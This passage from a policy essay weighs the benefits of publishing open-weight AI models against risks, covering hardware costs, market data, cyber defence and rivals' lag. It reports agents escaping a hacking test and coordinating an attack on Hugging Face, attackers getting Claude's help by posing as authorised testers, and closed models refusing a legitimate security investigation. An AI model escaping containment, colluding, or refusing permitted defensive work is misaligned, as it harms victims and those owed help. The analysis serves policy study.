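| Kimi K3, whole | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB |

K3 is 350 times the size of the small model, and at 4 bits it would fill the memory of 88 such laptops. The figure in the middle row is smaller because K3 is a *mixture of experts*, which activates only 16 of its 896 expert modules for each word or piece of a word. The selection changes from one step to the next, so the whole file has to be in fast memory for K3 to run quickly. A laptop could instead leave the weights on its drive and read in what each step needs. At 7 gigabytes a second, which is fast for a laptop drive, reading 52 gigabytes takes over seven seconds, so a 500-word answer of about 650 steps would take about 80 minutes. K3 also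 reasons at length before it answers, which adds many more steps.

Running K3 properly takes data-centre hardware. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes it running on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. The weights took up 102.75 of the 141 gigabytes on every chip, leaving the rest for conversations in progress. NVIDIA tested the model on eight newer chips. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a vendor's guide, calls Moonshot's advice to use 64 or more chips "a footnote" rather than a plan for sizing a system. A university or a large hospital group could afford two eight-chip servers, but a village practice would have to rent them and send its records out of the building.

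Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised the same difficulty in July 2025, in remarks reprinted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* He said that some models were becoming too big for many other people to use, and wondered whether sharing them mainly helped competitors. Meta's open-weight release of August 2026, Muse Glimmer, was deliberately small.

A model's size weakens the lock-in argument much less than the privacy argument. A customer with no hardware can switch to another of K3's hosts if theirs raises its prices or shuts down. The effect on reproducibility is in between, since a researcher can rent 16 chips for a week to repeat an experiment, but some departments won't pay for it.

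### Good open models, or the strongest one

The lock-in argument depends on having a fallback. The firm with $w = 10$ prefers the closed model and normally gains nothing from M's release. If it loses access to that model, it can use O, worth 70 to it with the weights, or M, worth 85, so M's release is worth 15 to it while the outage lasts. Averaged over a year, a 19-day outage makes the release worth about 0.8, or nothing if the firm can switch to a second closed vendor's model worth 88. The release is worth far more to a ministry that could lose every American model at once and permanently. The ministry still needs an open model good enough for its work, but that model may be some way behind the frontier.

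The privacy argument favours the strongest model for a fairly narrow group of users who can't send their data outside, have work that the best existing open model does badly, and own the hardware to run something larger. Large hospital groups, banks and defence ministries may qualify. The many smaller users whom advocates usually have in mind would gain more from a better model that runs on a laptop.

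Reproducibility is the most demanding of the three arguments, because reproducing a finding about the strongest model requires that model's weights or something close to them. The argument leaves open when the developer should publish them. While a provider still serves a pinned version of a model, others can check claims about its performance, though not about its internals. The need for the weights becomes pressing when the provider switches the model off. As of July 2026, OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4 for retirement on 23 October, and Wolfrath and colleagues had counted almost 2,500 biomedical papers that used it. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than the open models of 2026, so publishing its weights would add very little risk, and it would let other scientists keep checking those papers.

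## Innovation, research, defence and the spread of power: benefits said to grow with capability

A modest open model is often enough for a hospital that keeps its records in-house or a scientist who reruns an old experiment. Advocates make four other arguments that seem to depend on a strong model. They say outsiders will build more with it, safety researchers will learn more from it, defenders will be able to match attackers, and no small group will have the best AI to itself. These benefits probably grow as models improve, but closed services improve too, and releasing a model's weights adds only what those services don't already provide.

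In the earlier example, the open model O was worth 60 to a user, the new model M 75 and the closed model F 90, and a software firm that would pay 20 extra to hold the weights gained 5 from M's release. Suppose all three models become twice as useful, worth 120, 150 and 180, while the firm's 20 stays the same. M is then worth 170 to the firm, including the value of holding the weights, so the firm stays with the closed model at 180 and gains nothing from the release. The hospital, which can't use a closed service, sees its gain double from 15 to 30. As models improve, a release may therefore do more for people who can't use closed services and less for everyone else, unless the value of holding the weights rises in proportion.

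### Innovation

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated what customers save, and could save, by using open models. They matched test scores with daily prices and usage from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models. Open models handled about 21% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that providers bill for) but brought in only 4% of the revenue. They cost roughly a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. They are cheap because anyone with the hardware can sell access to them. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

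Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that cost more than some open model and also scored worse. For each one they moved its customers to the better open model and added up the savings:

$$S = \sum_i t_i\,(p_i - p_{j(i)})$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of tokens that customers bought from closed model $i$, $p_i$ is its price, and $p_{j(i)}$ is the price of the open model that beats it. On OpenRouter alone, the potential savings for 2025 were $104 million to $146 million, or 57–80% of customer spending there. For the whole market, Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate is $24.8 billion a year, and other methods give $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. They also estimated how much open models already save by supposing that their users switched to closed ones, which gave $350 million to $1.23 billion. On these figures, open models deliver at most a twentieth of the savings they could.

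The $24.8 billion figure should be read with caution, because OpenRouter carries just under 1% of the market and customers may have good reasons for paying more that test scores don't capture, such as reliability, support or reluctance to use a foreign model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this, and treat the unclaimed savings as a measure of how much such reasons matter. They also leave out chatbot subscriptions and models that firms have fine-tuned, so the figure misses much of what advocates mean by innovation. (Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which later signed the July letter.) For a decision about a new release, though, the main problem is that every open model $j(i)$ in the formula already existed. The savings are a reason for customers to use O, and a developer can't credit them to M. New releases do matter over time, because closed models improve and last year's open model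 stops beating them.

#### How much capability customers buy

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, measured the capability of the models people pay for, using an index from 0 to 1 that combines eight tests. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but half of all tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring about 0.44 or less, and nine-tenths went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Models used for programming averaged 0.51 and those for science 0.47, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. At the same score, an open model cost about 87% less than a closed one. OpenRouter's customers are mostly startups and app developers, and programming makes up nearly half of their usage, so demand for capability across the whole economy may be even lower than these figures suggest.

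Later spending records suggest the same thing. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. Claude Fable 5, which many considered the most capable model on sale, accounted for 6% of the tokens those businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they paid Anthropic. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

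The July letter that Nvidia and others signed similarly advises customers to reserve "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and run efficient, specialised models everywhere else. This is sensible, but it weakens the innovation argument for publishing the strongest models. If customers follow the advice, most of the benefit the signatories describe comes from models well behind the frontier.

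Open models have gained share quickly since Nagle and Yue's data ended, though how much depends on the measure. Tunguz, a venture investor, found in June 2026 that open models produced 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could assign to an open or a closed model. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reported that open models' share at Vercel, whose gateway lets developers route requests to many models, rose from about 11% in April to 62% on 22 August. Yet in July only 6.1% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January, and Kharazian saw no reduction in spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

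These numbers are compatible. Developers who use a routing service can switch models with little effort, and one long automated job on a cheap model can use more tokens than an office full of people. Open models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. If they still cost a sixth as much as closed ones, their 62% of tokens on Vercel would be only about a fifth of the spending there.

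#### Prices and products near the frontier

Low prices may not carry over to the strongest open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 reached the frontier "and was priced accordingly". After accounting for its token use and speed, K3 had no clear economic advantage over its closed rivals. Weaker competition among hosts may be part of the reason. Running K3 requires costly hardware (16 data-centre chips in one deployment report), and the larger hosts also need Moonshot's agreement. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was asking American cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. One model is limited evidence, and the paper acknowledges that a future open release could pass the closed frontier and stay cheap.

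Low prices also win fewer demanding customers than advocates tend to assume. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Closed models took the high-value work, while open models took lower-value work in high volume. Demirer and colleagues found that a 10% price cut brought slightly more than 10% extra use, but they were comparing hosts that sell the same model. Customers look for the cheapest host of a model they have already chosen, but a low price does little to make them choose a different model.

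Companies that make difficult products can change an open model to suit their needs. Nolan describes two firms that did this in August 2026. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained its Tenet model on top of K3 and said that Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters built a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and used it for document review previously done by Claude. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, said that a firm doesn't need ever-larger models if it specialises a good open one deeply enough.

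Harvey's case supports the release of near-frontier weights, because a weaker base model would presumably have produced a weaker legal assistant. But the evidence for Tenet's lead comes from Harvey itself. Harvey had also previously built its product by customising closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so closed vendors already sell some freedom to customise, though they set its limits and can withdraw the resulting model. For Thomson Reuters, a strong but not leading open model was enough.

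### Outside safety research

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* In it he considered open models good enough to help amateurs make biological weapons. He expected them to cause many deaths but thought the benefits were probably larger. He argued that open weights reduce the greater, later danger of very capable AI systems escaping human control, because they make the public more aware of what AI can do and help safety researchers outside the AI companies.

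Open weights help outside researchers in three ways. They can fine-tune a model for any purpose, such as planting a bad habit to see whether ordinary safety training removes it. They can work with a version that doesn't refuse, which matters for measuring dangerous abilities because a refusal looks the same as an inability. They can also record the model's internal calculations and look for signs that its answers differ from what it has computed. A closed service normally allows little of this. Greenblatt added that the benefit of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their own models. He also noted that open weights help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he thought was probably bad.

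A commenter on the same page replied that Greenblatt overestimated the value of large models. The commenter's impression was that safety researchers had "barely used" the weights of DeepSeek's two big models, V3 and R1, and had instead worked with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 or with QwQ, which has 32 billion parameters. The commenter concluded that publishing the most capable small model is a separate decision from publishing a frontier model, and that small models provide most of the research benefit. The commenter also argued that small models become dangerous later, and that developers can remove biology from their training data at less commercial cost because customers who want a broad general model buy a larger one anyway.

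The memory formula from the previous section makes the commenter's impression plausible. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, each model's weights take up 671 gigabytes and need at least five of the 141-gigabyte chips that ran K3 in the deployment report. The 8-billion-parameter model fits on one. Training a model takes more memory than running it, and a researcher comparing twenty fine-tuned versions has to pay for twenty training runs.

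Greenblatt answered that researchers did use Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, that they would move to somewhat bigger ones, and that the benefit of large open models would grow as the tools for handling them improved. He pointed out that a model of that size could come close to the best models of the day. He saw a substantial chance that further open releases would basically not matter and some chance that they would be very important.

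Neither of them counted anything. The commenter had looked for papers that used V3 or R1 and seen few. A proper count would record the size of the model in each safety paper and whether a smaller one would have been enough, which is harder to judge. But the commenter's impression fits what Seger and colleagues found in 2023 about research into models' inner workings.

The research topic probably matters more than the year. Someone developing a method, such as a way to detect planted habits, can work on a small model and expect much of the method to transfer, but someone studying a behaviour needs a model that shows it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open models. According to the outside review that Nolan cites, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and roughly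 700 joined the attack. Models with 8 billion parameters are unlikely to organise themselves like that. As models improve, more of the behaviour that worries safety researchers may be absent from small models, and the benefit of strong open models would then grow, as Greenblatt predicted.

METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that reviewed the attack, worked without open weights. If a developer lets outsiders in, the benefit of closed access can rise as fast as the developer's own models improve. But outsiders depend on the developer's consent, which is easier to get after a public disaster than before one. Researchers can study open weights without consent, though larger models take more computing power to study, and K3 is about four times the size of R1. Unless computing grants or better tools make up the difference, the research benefit of a release will rise more slowly than the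 model's capability. The extra computing power for researchers that the July letter calls for would help whether or not anyone publishes another frontier model.

### Defence

The July letter opposes a ban on open weights partly because defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. This argument depends on two assumptions, that closed services don't already give defenders such models and that defenders gain more from a release than attackers do. Dario Amodei doubted the second in his reply on Anthropic's website, writing that attackers were at least as likely to gain more. His main example was biology, where preparing a defence may take years longer than preparing an attack.

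Who gains depends on what each side could use before. The simulated 32-step network attack gives convenient figures: 11 for the best earlier open model, 17 for K3 and 28.5 for the strongest closed models. As a rough measure, suppose each side's strength is the score of the best model it can put to work. K3's release then has these effects:

| Before the release | Defenders have only the older open model | Defenders have the closed frontier |
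|---|---|---|
| **Attackers have only the older open model** | Both rise from 11 to 17 | Attackers rise from 11 to 17, defenders gain nothing |
| **Attackers have the closed frontier** | Defenders rise from 11 to 17, attackers gain nothing | Neither side gains |

The signatories' argument is strongest in the bottom-left case, and Amodei worries about the top-right one. Evidence from 2026 shows that both occur.

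#### What attackers used

Attackers have bypassed the safeguards of closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) relays a WIRED report on four hacking groups studied by the security company CrowdStrike. Between May and August, the groups attacked health-care organisations in Argentina and government targets in Brazil and Colombia, among others. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and often persuaded the models to help by presenting the work as authorised security testing. CrowdStrike could study these groups because they had left their own servers open to the internet. More careful groups may choose different models, so the preference for Claude may not be general.

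The campaign that CrowdStrike disclosed on 29 October relied mainly on DeepSeek. A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China used a program called ARTEX to direct many AI agents at once. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, all from a single controller. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a skilled person types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of the targets, but in its own report it confirmed activity after the break-in at nine. The larger number includes intrusions that CrowdStrike inferred with moderate confidence. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) had already reported in August that state-affiliated groups had more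 than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks.

It is unclear how much open weights mattered to Vapor Panda. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg in November, explain that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings. No vendor monitors a downloaded model, either. But CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the tools as DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM", which leaves open whether the group ran the weights itself or paid for a hosted service. If it paid DeepSeek or another host, the case is evidence about lax vendors, since a closed model from a lax vendor would have served as well. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* adds that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that a human operator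 stayed in charge throughout.

Price may matter as much as the absence of supervision. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That much input would cost $210 with GLM-5.3-Flash, for which its maker, Z.ai, charges $0.15 per million tokens, and $14,000 with Fable 5, at roughly $10 per million. Discounts for repeated text would lower both figures. The cheap models that help a startup also let an attacker try 200 targets on a budget that might cover only a few with the best model.

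#### What defenders used

The clearest case for open weights in defence comes from Hugging Face. Its staff first tried to investigate the July attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an exploit from launching one. Brookings reports that the team then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help work out how the intrusion had happened.

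The closed models that refused the work came from a company whose best systems are far better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the model that reached step 11 in the simulated attack. Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work, and a moderately capable one was enough. Because GLM-5.2 was already public, the episode is an argument for releasing a stronger model only where an investigation would have been beyond GLM-5.2. A closed vendor could also relax its refusals for customers it has verified as defenders. Anthropic does something like this with Mythos, though its chosen partners lost access to Mythos 5 in June along with everyone else.

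The victims of the campaign that CrowdStrike disclosed in October may not have needed a comparable model to defend themselves. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists CrowdStrike's advice, which is to change signing keys and passwords after a suspected leak, patch appliances that face the internet, limit what cloud accounts may do, and install monitoring software on every server. (CrowdStrike sells such software, and it signed the July letter.) An organisation can do all of this without its own AI model, though a model might help it do so faster.

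#### How the balance shifts with capability

Stronger safeguards on closed models would push both attackers and defenders towards open ones. If filters like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 work, attackers can no longer use frontier closed models, and honest defenders without special access are refused more often. An open release then helps both, which is the top-left case in the table.

Even if an open release improves attackers' and defenders' capabilities equally, the effects can be unequal. K3 completed none of the 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest closed models completed 20. An open release that closed that gap would give attackers a capability they had never been able to use without supervision. The defenders who most need that capability, such as software companies and national cyber agencies, could get it from closed vendors if the vendors trusted them. Other defenders,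 such as the only security officer at a small hospital, might gain a lot from a strong open model if they had the hardware and time to use it. The defensive benefit of a release therefore grows with capability, and it grows fastest for people whom closed vendors neglect. The benefit to attackers also grows, and nobody has yet measured which grows faster in cybersecurity.

### The spread of power

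In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the greatest risk from AI is that one government or company gains too much power over it. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him as "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific dangers that others discuss. He proposes putting the technology "in everybody's hands". The same month, Scott Alexander described the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs" in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He argued that a person who holds the weights owns the AI, while a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic uses it under rules that the company sets and can change. Alexander is sympathetic to this argument, though he is neutral on whether governments should restrict open weights.

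The argument gets stronger with capability because people and firms depend more on AI as it improves. The firm that values holding the weights at only 10 uses the closed model, worth 90 to it, and its best alternative is O at 70. The closed vendor can raise its price or worsen its terms by up to 20 before the firm does better by leaving. If M comes out, the alternative is worth 85, and the vendor can take only 5. The firm never switches, so the earlier formula credited it with no gain, but its bargaining position has improved by 15. If the firm hands ten times as much of its work to AI, and every value rises tenfold, including what it would pay for the weights, the vendor can take up to 200 without M and up to 50 with it. The release is then worth 150 in bargaining power. Something similar holds for a citizen whose job search, medical advice and news all pass through one company's model,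 though nobody could put a figure on the benefit.

All this depends on a small gap between open and closed models. Competition among closed vendors also limits their power over customers, since a firm can threaten to move from Anthropic to OpenAI. But a handful of vendors may raise prices together, and the US government can give orders to all the American ones. Brookings also worries that a few dominant closed companies would shape regulation to keep newcomers out. Alexander concedes that people could stay free in other ways, but thinks these are fewer and harder.

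#### Where computing power limits the argument

Releasing a model's weights gives everyone the same model, but how many copies they can run still depends on how many chips they have. A university with 16 suitable chips can run one copy of K3, while a company with 160,000 can run ten thousand and have them write software, search for drugs or look for flaws day and night. The number of copies matters more as models become able to do more work by themselves. Amodei wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them", but compute is most of the cost for a model of K3's size.

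Zuckerberg's plan has the same limit. He promises everybody free or affordable access, and paying users would get their computing through an auction that he says will find the lowest possible price. But an auction gives the most computing to whoever bids the most. Most people would also use these tools on Meta's machines, which in Alexander's terms is renting. Meta did open the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised those of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg also wants a private mode in which Meta can't see a user's information, but Meta would still decide what the service does.

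People who have a model's weights also can't easily make the next model. Alexander recalls that in 2016 he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they imagined AI as algorithms that could simply leak, which would have let anyone with a powerful open model run a frontier laboratory. Progress turned out to take enormous amounts of computing, so people who download a model can use it but generally can't build a better one. This makes open weights less frightening but also less liberating, because the companies with the chips keep moving ahead.

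The owners depend on those companies to release the weights of later models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released its latest flagship without the weights. Thomson Reuters can keep using the Qwen version it built on for as long as it likes, but it has no claim on the next one.

Releasing model weights cannot prevent some kinds of concentration of power. Amodei's greatest fear is an authoritarian state that secretly trains a superior model and gives it to its army and police. An American company would not stop this by publishing its weights, and might even help, because the state could build on the published model. A commenter on Greenblatt's page gave the example of North Korea, which probably couldn't build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one for dangerous purposes. Giving everyone access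 to AI weakens monopolies but also strengthens governments and groups that most advocates of spreading power would rather keep weak.

### How much each benefit needs a near-frontier model

Ranked by how much they depend on an open model close to the frontier, the four come out in this order:

1. **Spread of power.** A vendor's hold over its customers depends on how much better its model is than the best one they can own, so an open model two years behind barely loosens it. Even a near-frontier release does only part of the job while a few companies own most of the chips.
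2. **Defence.** Defenders need a strong open model when attackers have one and closed vendors won't serve the defenders. Hugging Face managed with a model that got less than half as far as the closed frontier in the simulated attack, but an investigation of a subtler intrusion might not.
3. **Outside safety research.** Methods can mature on small models. The need for large ones will rise if the behaviour worth studying appears only in the most capable systems and their developers refuse access.
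4. **Innovation.** Half the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025 went to models scoring less than two-thirds as high as the best one. Only a few products, such as Harvey's, have a plausible need for more.

The last two are hard to rank. Harvey at least built something on K3, while the commenter on Greenblatt's page found few safety researchers who had used DeepSeek's large models.

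## Testing the claim that withholding weights is futile

A developer who accepts the futility claim needn't weigh benefits against harm, because withholding a model would deprive honest users of a few months of good work and stop nobody who means harm. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a similar argument about the United States. He writes that if the country gave up on open-weight models, Chinese ones would keep spreading abroad, and some might be more dangerous.

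The futility claim needs three things to be true of a new model M:

1. Rivals can build a model as good as M.
2. At least one of them will publish it.
3. The months before that happens are worth little.

Several groups have measured how quickly rivals catch up. There is much less evidence on whether those rivals will release their weights, or on how much a delay of a few months would help.

### How far behind open models are

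Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. This criterion was lenient, since an open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of Epoch's resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

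The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American frontier in April 2026. CAISI measured eight. It had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen. Its method resembles the marking of an exam in which the questions vary in difficulty. If model $i$ has ability $a_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $d_j$, the chance of success is

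$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_i - d_j)}}$$

and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale the odds of solving a task triple with every 200 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were more than ten times as good.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern more broadly. It measures the time between a closed model first crossing a given score and an open model doing so. This lag was roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open models probably tune them to public tests or let test questions slip into the training data, which would shorten the lag on those tests. Part of the difference may also be an artefact, because people who run private tests often use outside hosts to protect their questions, and a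 host can run an open model slightly badly without anyone noticing.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On those 17 benchmarks it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. For reasoning models it took 8.5 months. For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They say the time has halved with each era, but two halvings are not many to base a trend on. They also say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although they concede that Kimi K3 outscores it on their own composite.

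For decisions about dangerous capabilities, a test of the capability in question is more useful than a general index. In July 2026, the UK's AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, published in June, matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, has a 16 October entry that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 was by then the strongest open model on Epoch's cyber index.

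K3 shows how easily people confuse a lag in general capability with a lag in dangerous capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalled that Dario Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and noted that ten weeks later K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, none of which tested hacking. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on hacking, it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

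All these figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open model has matched, but a developer deciding about M needs to know how long open models will take to match M. The two are equal only if progress is steady, and it hasn't been. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned that its July result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. About half a year is a reasonable estimate for a developer at the closed frontier, with a real chance of a longer wait after a jump.

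### What lets rivals catch up

The companies that publish weights have far less computing power than the leading developers. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho writes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. He asks how a poorer lab might make up the difference.

A poorer lab could try to catch up by inventing better methods, but richer labs have at least as many good researchers and more chips to test their ideas. It could also copy its rivals. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But even a lab that knew a rival's recipe on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the rival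 would keep improving its models in the meantime.

Ho thinks distillation helps most. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. He guesses that distillation cuts the computing a lab needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. But distilled copies of R1 did worse than the original on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. R1 scored 71.5%, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Labs also still have to do some trial-and-error training of their own to get a good reasoning model.

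How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends largely on chips. Amodei argued on Anthropic's website that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips, but that distillation can bring it to within "a few months". If he is right, tighter controls on chips and on distillation would both lengthen the lag. Ho doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, but he is less sure after that, since Chinese labs can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or eventually buy good ones at home. The gap could also widen if leading labs use more copies of their best models for their own research.

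Withholding a model's weights gains little time if the developer guards them badly, because a leak can eliminate the delay. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

Developers' decisions about their own models also affect the lag, which the futility claim overlooks. A rival cannot distil a model that it cannot query, so keeping the strongest system away from the public slows rivals down. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at writing exploits. A plausible reason is that closed services block such answers, which leaves little for a copier to learn from. If so, rivals lag further behind in some dangerous capabilities than in general ability, and good safeguards help to keep it that way.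 Publishing M would remove the whole obstacle, because rivals could then train directly on top of M.

An open model that is "as good as M" can also differ from M in price, which matters to attackers with many targets. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task, and the closed model it matched, Opus 4.5, cost $12.50.

So rivals can usually match M eventually. For a mid-ranked developer, that may take weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6 all came out between late January and late April 2026. For the developer of the best closed model in the world, it takes about half a year.

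### Whether rivals will publish

Building a model and publishing its weights are separate decisions, and companies change their minds about publishing. Ho cites Meta as an example. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in July 2024 calling open source the path forward, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation of models closed. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's success with R1. Baidu's reversal weakens the futility claim a little, because it suggests that one release can cause others. A developer that publishes because it expects rivals to publish may therefore help cause their releases.

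Two developers can even justify their releases by citing each other's. Suppose A and B have equally strong models. Releasing either model alone does 100 units of harm and 40 of good. Releasing both adds 5 units of good through competition and no further harm. The table gives the total effect on the world.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0 | −60 |
| **A publishes** | −60 | −55 |

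If B is going to publish, A raises the total slightly by publishing too, from −60 to −55. If B is going to withhold, A's release lowers the total from 0 to −60. B faces the same choice, so both can settle on withholding or both on publishing. If both publish, each can truthfully say that its own release did no extra harm, but together they leave the world 55 worse off than if both had withheld.

How sure of B does A have to be? Let $p$ be the probability that B publishes. Publishing is the better choice for A only if

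$$5p > 60(1 - p)$$

which means $p$ must exceed 60/65, or about 92%. "A rival might release something similar" falls well short of that. The bar drops once A has its own reasons to publish. If A gains 10 for itself in customers or reputation, it needs only 77%. If it gains more than 60, it publishes whatever B does, and B is then right to say that withholding won't keep such a model from the public.

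Developers can escape from the bottom-right cell if each can check that the other is holding back. Hedlin thinks this is easier between equals. If the United States and China both had frontier open-weight models, he argues, their promises would be comparable, whereas an American proposal to limit models that only China publishes would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. This has some merit, but his measures for reaching equality would shorten the lag that an agreement to hold back is supposed to protect. He proposes large federal payments for American open-weight models, and suggests that closed labs sell open-weight labs the right to distil their best systems. His case depends on the new models being safer than the Chinese ones they displace.

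#### China's draft export controls

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese (Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8), so a forecast about rivals is largely about a handful of Chinese firms and one government. That government's signals changed in October 2026, when, according to Ding and Anderson, the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict overseas deployment of language models that Beijing deems "world-leading". In early November China's top economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Several Chinese companies have since released models with weaker offensive abilities.

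The draft makes it less likely that a Chinese lab will publish a model equal to M within months, at least in cyber capabilities. In the example above, lowering that probability from 95% to 80% would change A's decision from publishing to withholding. But the draft may change before it takes effect, and its impact depends largely on how officials apply "world-leading" and whether putting a file on a public website counts as deploying it overseas. The prohibited uses that Ding and Anderson list concern infrastructure, government networks and the military, not biology. Developers in other countries could also publish an equal model.

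Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in the Asia Pacific region, thinks Beijing sees these capabilities as strategic assets. If so, China would be keeping its best hacking models for itself. That would not reassure its adversaries, but it would keep the models out of general circulation. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The Chinese draft would apply to developers before they release the weights.

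American policy has so far done less about open releases at home. The Commerce Department's June order covered two closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk did not yet seem to include open models. Amodei accepts that the compulsory tests he wants would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to them. He thinks China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because it also has an interest in preventing them.

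### What a few months are worth

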